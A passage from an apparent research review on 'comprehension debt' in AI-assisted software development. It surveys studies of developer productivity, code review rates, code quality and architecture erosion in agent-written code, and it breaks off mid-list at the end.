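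On this account, troubleshooting starts when something puzzling happens and the developer realises that her mental model is wrong or incomplete. She then probes the system, for example by running a narrow test or changing one small thing, and uses her experience of past problems to decide where to look. She has finished when she can explain the behaviour, which means that her mental model has improved.

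When refunds in a newly added currency fail at an online shop, a developer might first issue the same refund in the old currency. If that works, she can trace both refunds through the code until they diverge, where she will find the failing one waiting for a record that never arrives. She has located the failure, but she still has to learn why the code waits before she can safely remove the wait.

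The intuition that guides this search draws on general knowledge of how software tends to fail and on familiarity with the particular code. A team with comprehension debt can have plenty of general knowledge but lack familiarity with its own code. One interviewee said that an error is easy to trace in code you know intimately and hard to trace in a service you know little about.

Familiarity can also mislead. Another interviewee described solving the wrong problem because it resembled one he had seen before. The engineer in Ginac's story made the same kind of mistake by going straight to the check on payment keys when the fault was in a newer change.

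Starr and Storey argue that prolonged confusion uses up a person's capacity to pay attention. Tired developers described missing something in front of them, or seeing the opposite of what was there. If attention does run out this way, a fault that requires twice as much reasoning may take more than twice as long to find.

The theory explains why unfamiliar code should be hard to repair, but it doesn't measure how hard. The developers described their experiences from memory, and the interviews were not specifically about AI. Starr and Storey cite two laboratory studies of Copilot, by Vaithilingam and colleagues (24 people) and by Barke and colleagues (20 people). In both, developers found it easier to start with the tool but harder to troubleshoot the code it generated. Both studies used early versions of Copilot, so the size of the problem may have changed a good deal.

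Oertel, Klünder and Hebig's participants also found fewer planted errors in an unseen AI-written program than in their own. But the study didn't include an unseen human-written program, so the gap may be due to the difficulty of debugging someone else's code rather than to AI.

Human-written code is also hard to debug when nobody has recorded the reasons behind it. Starr and Storey describe an experiment by Böhme and colleagues in which 12 professionals diagnosed 27 real faults. The professionals considered four of the faults very difficult because nobody had documented certain settings, functions or data structures.

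### Misjudged progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a widely cited trial of how AI affects programming speed. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% range from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). But the developers thought AI was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research*.

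The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% is of historical interest, but the misjudgement is still relevant to comprehension debt. The recorded times covered whole tasks, including any time developers spent checking and correcting the AI's work, though they don't show how much time that took. Developers may have misjudged the effect because they noticed the typing they avoided more than the extra checking.

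METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, for several reasons:

- Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.
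- Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.
- Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it by hand, and one finished none of these tasks.
- People who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

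The missing tasks were therefore likely to be the ones where AI saved the most time. Running several agents at once would also make it hard to measure time spent on checking. A developer who reviews one agent's work while two others are running, and stops twice to answer their questions, can hardly say how many minutes she spent understanding the first change.

People's estimates of the speedup from AI are now much higher. In a METR survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, possibly because they had the earlier findings in mind. Developers' errors about speed are a reason to test how well they understand their code instead of asking them, though these errors don't prove that they misjudge their understanding too.

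### What a decisive experiment would need

To measure the effect of comprehension debt, researchers would need real measurements for all four figures in the voucher table. They could have teams build systems over several months, some with coding agents and others mostly by hand, while the researchers keep changing the requirements as customers do. Half the teams would then repair and extend their own systems. The other half would first swap systems with a team that had worked in the same way, then repair and extend the ones they received.

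The difference in speed between teams working on their own system and teams working on a stranger's would show how much understanding the system helped. If this difference were smaller for systems built by agents, and the teams that built those systems were slower than the teams that wrote theirs by hand, the gap between those two groups would show how much the missing understanding slowed them down.

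Researchers could remove a member from each team halfway through to see whether the others can manage without them. They could also ask teams to explain each planted fault. Marking the answers should be feasible, since the professionals in Böhme and colleagues' experiment gave essentially the same explanation for each fault. Teams should be free to use agents for some of the repairs, as they would at work. If they repaired a stranger's system with agents as quickly and safely as their own, their lack of understanding would have hindered them little.

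Such an experiment would be very expensive. Borg and colleagues needed 128 people to detect a medium-sized effect. If teams varied as much as individuals, the experiment would need 128 teams. With four developers per team working for three months, that is 128 person-years of work. METR's experience also suggests that few developers would agree to work without AI for that long.

A more practical experiment would give every team coding agents and require a random half of the teams to have a developer explain each change to a colleague before merging it. This would not compare AI-written with handwritten code, but it would show whether teams can still understand their code when agents write it, and how much extra time that takes.

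## What repositories and delivery records show

A long experiment on comprehension debt may be too expensive to run, but software projects already have records of years of real work. A version history contains every change, so researchers can analyse the code before and after each one. Pull requests show who reviewed a change and what they wrote about it. Many companies also log incidents (failures in live software).

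Researchers have to infer comprehension debt, because none of these records shows what anyone understood. The refund fix at the online shop would have looked fine in all of them, since nobody reverted it (undid the change) and it caused no incident until the shop added a second currency. Records can show conditions in which the debt is likely to build up, such as more code and fewer careful reviews, and trouble that it might have caused.

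### Warnings and complexity

If AI tools made code worse, it would be harder to understand, whoever was responsible for it. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 popular GitHub projects to find out what AI tools add to them. They identified AI-written commits by the traces that five tools (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) leave in version control, such as the tool's email address or a line naming it as co-author. This method rarely labels human-written commits as AI-written, but it misses AI use that leaves no trace.

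The researchers checked the files before and after each commit with static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. They attributed a problem to the commit only if the problem was new and on a line the commit had changed.

| Kind of problem | Common example | Added by AI commits | Compared with the number they fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell (a sign that code will be hard to maintain) | Catching every error, whatever its cause | 432,748 | 7,069 fewer |
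| Correctness | Using a variable that doesn't exist | 28,931 | More |
| Security | Building a file path from unchecked input | 22,687 | About 1.5 times as many |

Only 9.1% of the commits added any problem that the analysis could detect.

About 82% of the correctness problems were undefined names, which an ordinary checking tool can find without any theory of the program. In one case, Devin passed on a value called "cache" that did not exist in that part of the program, and it took 42 days for the project's maintainer to fix it. Such mistakes are better evidence of missing checks than of missing understanding, so they give little support to Wheeler's view that these results show AI is good at surface patterns and fails where a change requires a theory of the program.

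Of the problems the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) and those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that most problems disappear early or not at all, although the two groups contain different problems. A problem also counts as gone if somebody deletes or rewrites the whole file, so its disappearance doesn't mean anyone noticed it.

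Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written commits with human ones, because they could not be sure which commits were purely human. Their results therefore can't show that AI writes worse code than people do.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a configuration file for the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the adopters. If complexity grew by 50% in the adopting projects and 20% in the others, for instance, only the difference would count as an effect of Cursor. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. Their similar trends before adoption make this plausible but can't prove it.

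After adoption, projects had 30% more static-analysis warnings than expected, and their code was 42% more complex, measured by how hard its branches and loops are to follow. Both increases lasted. Duplicated code rose by 7%, but that could be due to chance.

Most of this happened because the projects had grown. After allowing for the amount of code and the pace of work, the researchers found no effect of Cursor on warnings, but the code was still 9% more complex. They call the extra complexity a "comprehension tax". It would make the code slower to learn, but a complexity score, like any measure of code quality, doesn't show how well anyone knows the code.

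### Output and releases

Cursor raised the projects' commits by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and the gain then disappeared. He et al. think that many developers tried the tool, became frustrated and stopped using it. Output was still higher in months when a project was editing its Cursor configuration, which fits this explanation. Roughly the same pattern would appear if the faster work had left developers with code they couldn't follow, but that explanation fits less well. He et al. estimate that extra complexity does slow later work, but complexity would have had to roughly quadruple to cancel out the gain from Cursor.

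Hao He, who led the Cursor study, also led a study of a software company where the gains lasted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

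AI use explains at least part of the increase. Judging by colleagues who did not use AI in the same months, developers who did produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests as they would have without it. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

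Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, output rose by only 12%, an increase that could be due to chance. Developers may gain less in old code because they need to know more about the existing code to change it safely. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of needing that knowledge.

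More code does not necessarily lead to more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Yet developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to an article by MIT Sloan. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but total app use did not rise.

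At face value, 180% more commits and 30% more releases mean about 2.2 times as many commits per release. A team that wanted to understand everything it released would have about twice as much to study each time, unless the commits had become smaller.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, the ratio of AI to human effort would rise by only about 2.5%, because neither can easily replace the other. The human effort that is hard to replace may include understanding the code, testing it or deciding what to build, but the estimate doesn't separate them.

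### Reverts, incidents and rewriting

Output rose at the company that He and colleagues studied, but reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. A developer's share of reverts did not rise after they started using AI. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

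This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weak evidence about comprehension debt, since the refund fix would have passed both tests. To revert a change safely, a team has to know which change caused the failure and what now depends on it. Developers who don't know may add a patch instead, which would keep the revert rate low. The researchers note that their measures miss incidents and poor maintainability.

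Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* is much more alarming. It draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells software for analysing such data, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need to monitor AI's effects. For each team, it compared the two quarters when developers used AI least with the two when they used it most.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
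|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Lines deleted relative to lines added | +861% |

The incident figures are hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 58% while incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet developers merged 16% more of them. The figures may come from different sets of teams, or a few extreme teams may have distorted the averages, so the tripling is a poor guide to what a typical team should expect.

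The 58% rise is easier to believe, but Faros had no comparison group. A company that gains customers or starts logging small failures will record more incidents with or without AI. The report also omits every measure that had no statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers can't see what stayed the same.

The largest change is in code churn, which Faros defines as the ratio of lines deleted to lines added in a quarter. If a team used to delete 10 lines for every 100 it added, a rise of 861% would mean deleting 96. Faros gives three possible reasons:

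- Developers accept AI-written code quickly, then replace it when it turns out not to work well enough.
- AI makes it affordable to clean up old systems that teams had left alone for years.
- Developers return sooner to code they were never satisfied with.

Faros acknowledges that its data can't show whether the 861% figure reflects waste or repair. It suggests checking the age of the deleted lines. If an agent wrote them three weeks ago, the team is probably redoing recent work, whereas deleting lines from 2015 suggests a clean-up.

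The age of the lines would still be weak evidence of whether anyone understands the code. A developer who replaces a three-week-old function may have worked out exactly why it fails, or she may have asked an agent for a new one because nobody could follow the first. This also makes it hard to interpret the finding that code written by agents churns more, which He and colleagues cite from a study by Popescu and colleagues.

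### How much people review

Of these records, code reviews come closest to showing whether anyone understood a change, because a reviewer has to understand it to judge it properly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird in which reviewers said that understanding the change was their main difficulty. It also cites the study for the point that reviews spread knowledge through a team, a benefit the team loses if it leaves reviewing to an AI.

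At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high by the end, so the percentages alone don't show how much the counts changed. The next table gives approximate counts for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle.

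| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so they may have learned more about new code in total. But nine times as many pull requests had no human review. The team could therefore have gained both understanding and comprehension debt. How much of each it gained depends largely on how carefully people read the pull requests in the middle row, because a silent approval may follow an hour of careful reading or a glance at the title.

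The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people had little spare capacity for careful review. Careful review did not get faster either. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by carefully reviewing a smaller share of its changes.

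AI-written pull requests received 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The decline in human review seems to have come from the volume of changes rather than from greater trust in AI.

Public projects show a similar pattern. In those that received pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. Across the 33,596 agent-written pull requests in the study, 61% had no recorded review and people took part in reviewing only 16%. That low overall figure therefore reflects which projects the agents were working in more than how reviewers respond to agents.

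In those same projects, though, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with less than 2% on people's pull requests. Telling an agent to fix a failing test takes less understanding than explaining why a design won't work. The remaining comments range from detailed criticism to "looks good to me", so the study doesn't show how many involved real thought.

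Bodkin and colleagues found much higher review rates at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it.

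The two studies differ partly because they define review differently. Bodkin and colleagues count a formal approval as a review even if it has no comment, whereas Duma and colleagues treat pull requests without comments as unreviewed. At the company with the doubling target, about half of all pull requests were formally approved without any comments.

Human review was least common for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, usually with automation. By mid-2026, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these pull requests. The rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents can't fully explain the lack of review.

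Faros reports a 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges, which points in the same direction. But without the starting level, this could mean that unreviewed changes went from 3% to 4% of the total or from 40% to 53%.

Comment counts don't measure how deep a review went. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than those from people, although projects merged the agents' pull requests faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. Extra discussion may mean that reviewers are learning how the code works, the code has more faults, or the agent needs more instructions.

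Review time is also a poor measure. Median review time in Faros's data was more than five times as high with heavy AI use, but the figure came from systems that track which stage a task has reached. It therefore includes waiting time, and a task marked "in review" for a week may get only five minutes of attention.

### Worse code, more code or less understood code

A rise in faults or incidents could mean that AI writes worse code, that teams have more code that can fail, or that developers understand their code less well. All three may be true at once. To see how to separate them, suppose the online shop's codebase grows from 200,000 lines to 300,000 in a year. Faults rise from 20 a month to 36, and the average repair takes five hours instead of three, so total repair time rises from 60 hours a month to 180.

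- With 50% more code and the same number of faults per line, the shop would have 30 faults a month and spend 90 hours on them. More code therefore accounts for 30 of the 120 extra hours.
- The other six faults suggest that the code is worse, or that the new features are harder to get right. At the old speed of repair, they would add 18 hours.
- The remaining 72 hours come from slower repairs. Either the new code is harder to follow, or the developers know it less well.

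In this example, comprehension debt could be the biggest problem, but a manager who counted only faults would miss it. Even with repair times, the manager couldn't tell whether the code is confusing or is clear but nobody has studied it. Comparing the shop's own developers with strangers, as in the voucher file example, would show which it is.

| Reading | What to measure | Result that would support it |
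|---|---|---|
| More code | Faults and warnings per thousand lines | The totals rise but the rates stay the same |
| Worse code | Faults per thousand lines and complexity, compared with human-written code of the same size, age and purpose | AI-written code scores worse |
| Less understood code | Repair times for similar faults, for the team and for strangers, and whether the team can explain the code | The team is hardly faster than strangers and can't explain the code |

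The Cursor study by He and colleagues comes closest to separating the first two readings. It mostly supports "more code", though the extra 9% complexity is some evidence of worse code. None of the studies measured what the third row requires. Falling review rates make the third reading plausible, but Bodkin and colleagues warn that such figures, whether falling or steady, can't prove that comprehension is poor or good.

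Companies could test whether reviewing code gives a team useful understanding by linking records they already have. For each fault, they could look up whether the change that caused it received written comments, silent approval or no review, then compare repair times. If reviewing does give a team useful understanding, faults in changes with written comments should be quicker to repair. The comparison would be unfair if reviewers commented mainly on difficult changes, so a company could choose at random which low-risk changes need a written human review. It would also have to record whether a person or an agent found the cause of each fault, because a quick repair by an agent would not be evidence of what the team knew.

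## How architecture erodes when agents extend code step by step

Code became more complex in the projects that adopted Cursor, but both people and agents had worked on it. To isolate the agents' effect, several research groups in 2026 gave agents one request after another and made them continue each time from the code they had already written. The groups focused mainly on the program's architecture, meaning its main parts, what each is responsible for, and which may depend on which.

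In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (1992), Dewayne Perry and Alexander Wolf gave the field its founding definition of an architecture as elements, form and rationale. In the online shop, the elements include the refund code, the payment code and the order database. The form includes rules about how these fit together, for example that only the payment code may contact the bank. The rationale is the reason for such a rule, perhaps to guard against double charges in one place.

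Perry and Wolf described two ways an architecture decays. Erosion comes from changes that violate the architecture, which they compared to removing a load-bearing wall. Drift comes from changes that disregard it. These may not break any rule, but they leave the structure less coherent and harder to adapt. Programmers now often call both erosion.

Architectures eroded long before AI. Meir Lehman drew up his laws of software evolution in the 1970s after studying an IBM operating system. According to one of them, a program in use becomes more complex as people change it, unless somebody works to reduce the complexity. Agents' code may well erode too, so the important questions are how fast it erodes and whether agents work to reduce its complexity.

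Architecture erosion and comprehension debt make each other worse. Eroded code takes longer to learn, and a team that doesn't know an architectural rule, such as "only the payment code may contact the bank", will approve a change that breaks it.

### How local patches add up

Suppose the shop gives an agent three requests in three separate sessions:

1. Refund orders paid by card. The agent writes one function that checks the order, contacts the bank through the payment code and records the refund.
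2. Refund orders paid with gift vouchers. The smallest change that works is a branch in the same function that skips the bank and restores the voucher's balance.
3. Support a second currency. Both branches now need an exchange rate, so the agent adds a lookup to each.

Each change is reasonable and passes its tests. But the function now mixes payment methods with currencies, so a developer who adds a third payment method has to handle currencies too. Someone who had known about these changes in advance might have separated calculating the amount from paying it.

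The agent in the third session has only the code, which doesn't show whether the single function was a deliberate design or just the quickest way to fulfill the first request. Following the existing pattern is the safe choice, so later code builds on early choices, and each addition makes them harder to replace.

Agents make architectural decisions that nobody reviews as such, and different wordings of a prompt can produce differently structured systems for the same task. Konrad and colleagues call this "vibe architecting", according to *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026).

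### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how such choices accumulate by giving agents 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation.

The requirements describe only what the program should do when somebody uses it, so the agent has to choose the internal structure. It never sees the tests, which might give away what a good structure looks like. One of the problems is a tool for searching through source code:

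1. Search Python files for an exact text or a text pattern.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Search by the structure of the code. A pattern such as print($X) should find every use of "print", whatever is in the brackets.
4. Select parts of the code by type, and fix matches automatically.
5. Add support for Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that builds Python-specific logic into the search at the first checkpoint will have to rework it at the second and fifth. If it handles each language separately, it can add a language without changing the rest of the code. In one solution, a single 117-line function held most of the decision logic by the last checkpoint. It looped over the search rules, with a branch for each kind of rule and more branches for the matches.

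A program passes a checkpoint only if it passes all of that checkpoint's tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model passed every checkpoint of any problem. This measure is harsh because one mistake at the start can make a program fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the new tests counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of core features counted.

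Across all models, the pass rate on core features fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. Erosion may have caused some of this fall, but the later requirements may also have been harder. The researchers could have separated the two effects by having some agents attempt the last checkpoint from a well-structured solution. They chose not to replace the agents' code because they wanted the agents to face the consequences of their own decisions.

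### How the two scores work

Orlanski and colleagues measured the code itself with two scores. The structural erosion score is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly the number of branches in a function plus one. Each function f gets a mass that also takes account of its length in lines of source code (SLOC):

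mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) ÷ (total mass of all functions)

Suppose the shop's refund code has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide and pay the refund | 18 | 100 | 18 × 10 = 180 |
| Format the amount | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Record the refund | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

Only the function that decides the refund has a complexity above 10, so the score is 180 ÷ 220, or 0.82. If an agent then patches the second currency into this function, increasing its complexity to 24 and its length to 144 lines, its mass becomes 288 and the score rises to 0.88. If a developer instead splits the function into several, each with a complexity of 10 or less, the score drops to 0.

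In small programs, the cutoff means a minor edit can change the score sharply. If the refund function had 100 lines and a complexity of 10, it would not count as complex, and the score would be 0. One more branch would raise the score to 110 ÷ 150, or 0.73.

The score also doesn't measure how the functions depend on each other. If the refund code started to contact the bank directly, it would violate the shop's architecture, but the score could stay at 0. The score therefore measures one symptom of architecture erosion, the build-up of complexity in a few places, and not whether a program still follows its design.

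The other score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that match a rule for wasteful code or are copies of other code) ÷ (all lines of code)

The verbosity score is the share of lines that match a rule or are copies, and a line that is both counts once. If 350 of 1,000 lines match a rule, 150 are copies and 60 are both, the score is 0.44. The result depends on the choice of rules. The paper used 137 rules and reported a verbosity of 0.48 for Opus 4.7. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists 341 patterns and a score of 0.36 for the same model and version of Claude Code. Their erosion scores for Opus 4.7 agree.

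### How quickly the code got worse

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs through a problem, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, it repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, and the agent had never written a shared function for them.

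Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, using up to 30 commits from each repository's history.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share where erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
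| Share where verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

So people's code usually got worse too, as Lehman would have expected, but more slowly. The difference in speed is hard to interpret because the steps differ. An agent's step adds a set of features to a small program, which can easily change much of the code. In the repositories, a step is the gap between two sampled commits, and even a year of work may touch only a small part of a large framework.

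The comparison also depends on the prompt. The agents' figures in the table come from a prompt that told them to meet the specification and gave no other instructions about quality. The researchers also gave three models an anti-slop prompt, which listed bad habits to avoid, such as huge functions and needless checks, and a plan-first prompt, which asked for a plan before any code.

| Model | Erosion: basic | Erosion: anti-slop | Erosion: plan-first | Passed: basic | Passed: anti-slop | Passed: plan-first |
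|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had lower average erosion than the human repositories. The agents' code started out better but still got worse at about the same rate. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better scores than it began with. The prompts also raised costs by 12.1% on average and tended to lower pass rates, though the largest drop for GPT-5.5 was only 13 of the 196 checkpoints.

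### Newer agents and feedback during the work

These results are already out of date. In October 2026, the newest models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard were still GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which newer models have replaced. Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026) lists a community rerun on six of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints, but Tabbit could not recheck the original source. If the figures are right, agents have improved a good deal at this task, though the six problems may not be typical of all 36.

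*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer models on 35 of the problems. When the models received no feedback on their code, their final programs had erosion scores of roughly 0.4 to 0.8, so the problem persists in newer models.

The researchers then tried giving the agents feedback on the problem. Each time an agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6, along with an instruction to simplify them. A control group got the same general advice about clean code at the same points, but no measurements.

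| Model | Final erosion with advice only | Change when the tool added measurements |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.428 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.692 |

Measurements removed nearly all the erosion and kept it low at every checkpoint, unlike the prompts in the original study. For Haiku, the repeated advice alone was almost enough.

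But the agents achieved this largely by splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues recalculated the scores as if every function with only one caller were still part of that caller, between 82% and 92% of the improvement disappeared for the other three models. Splitting can be legitimate. The researchers looked at 20 of the largest reductions, and in 17 the agent had divided the code into parts with a clear name and purpose. Those three models' programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches, so the code did become somewhat simpler.

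The simpler code was no more correct. With reports on both complexity and untested lines, the final programs passed 1.7 percentage points fewer hidden tests (range 3.6 fewer to 0.1 more). Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help in much larger programs that agents extend for much longer, but this experiment can't show whether it will.

The agents also updated existing open-source projects to their next release. Without complexity reports, the average erosion score started at about 0.33 and changed by less than a thousandth, partly because the original code still made up most of each project. The rapid erosion in SlopCodeBench was measured in small programs that agents wrote from scratch, so a company shouldn't expect its ten-year-old codebase to deteriorate at that speed.

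Other benchmarks of repeated extension mostly measure whether the code works. Orlanski and colleagues cite one by Deng and colleagues that chains agents' code across 98 milestones, with pass rates falling from 80% to 38%. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) runs all rounds in one session, so the agent can still refer to its earlier decisions, and releases the next request only once the code passes every test so far. Running the same problems with and without this memory would show how much of the damage comes from starting each session with only the code.

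### Duplicated logic and broken rules

Agents can also damage a design by rebuilding something the program already has. If the shop has a function that converts currencies and an agent writes another one for refunds, somebody who later corrects the rounding may fix only one. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such repetition in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project. They used an AI model to compare each new function with every existing one, and scored each pull request by its closest match. This method can catch functions that do the same thing but are written differently.

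The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's. The comparison covers only one project. It also scores each pull request by its highest match, so adding more functions tends to raise the score even if agents are no more likely than people to repeat any given function.

Huang and colleagues also analysed the tone of review comments across 3,858 pull requests to Python projects and found that reviewers were no more negative about agents' work than about people's. They take this as a sign that reviewers overlook the repetition. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer can point out a duplicate politely, but the explanation is plausible. A reviewer can only recognise duplicated logic if she knows the original exists, and nothing in the new code indicates that it does.

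How much damage a change does may depend on the existing architecture. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* compared two architectures under four sets of instructions, using eleven measures of structure. The effect of the instructions differed between the architectures, so it did not depend on the agent alone. SlopCodeBench's erosion score gave the opposite result to the study's own structural comparison, which is another reason not to treat a low score as proof of a sound design.

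### Whether eroded code is harder to work with

If the structural erosion score measured how hard code is to change, agents should do worse after a checkpoint with a high score. They hardly did. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how well several measures predicted the pass rate and the cost of the next checkpoint:

| Measure | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
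| Structural erosion score | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Changing the cutoff and the weight given to length made little difference. The amount of code was a better predictor than how its complexity was distributed, though programs also get longer as the requests get harder.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested the question more directly. They made six pairs of repositories, each with a clean and a messy version that did the same thing. Agents created three of the pairs by making a clean repository worse and the other three by tidying up a messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times in each version.

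The agent passed a similar share of the hidden tests in clean code (91.3%) and messy code (92.1%). But in clean code it used 7.1% fewer input tokens (the units in which models process text) and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

The saving came from tasks that spanned several modules, where clean code reduced input by 10.7% and roughly halved how often the agent returned to files it had edited. On tasks inside dense, complicated functions, the kind that raise the structural erosion score, input was 1.8% higher with clean code. For this agent, then, the connections between parts of the code mattered more than the complexity of any one function.

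Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells tools for keeping code clean. The results varied widely between tasks, and in 11 of the 27 where cleanliness could matter, the agent used more input in the clean version. Each attempt involved only one change, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra effort grows as an agent keeps adding to messy code.

None of this evidence shows how well people would cope with eroded code. An agent can reread a 240-line function in seconds and follow all its branches, whereas a person has to keep them in mind while looking for the right one. Orlanski and colleagues did not test their scores on developers. Researchers could do this with pairs of repositories like Trivedi and Schmitt's, giving each developer one version at random and timing the same repair. If developers took much longer in the eroded version, erosion would make comprehension debt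 worse even where it barely affects agents.

### Whether agents can restore the structure

Teams have always known that they should restructure code as it grows, but they have put it off because it takes time. If agents could do this work quickly and well, erosion might never build up.

In open-source projects, agents have mostly made smaller changes. Ottenhof, Penner and colleagues (2026), in *How do Agents Refactor*, compared agents' refactorings in 86 Java projects with developers' refactorings in 86 others. The agents' three most common kinds of change were all edits to annotations (labels attached to code):

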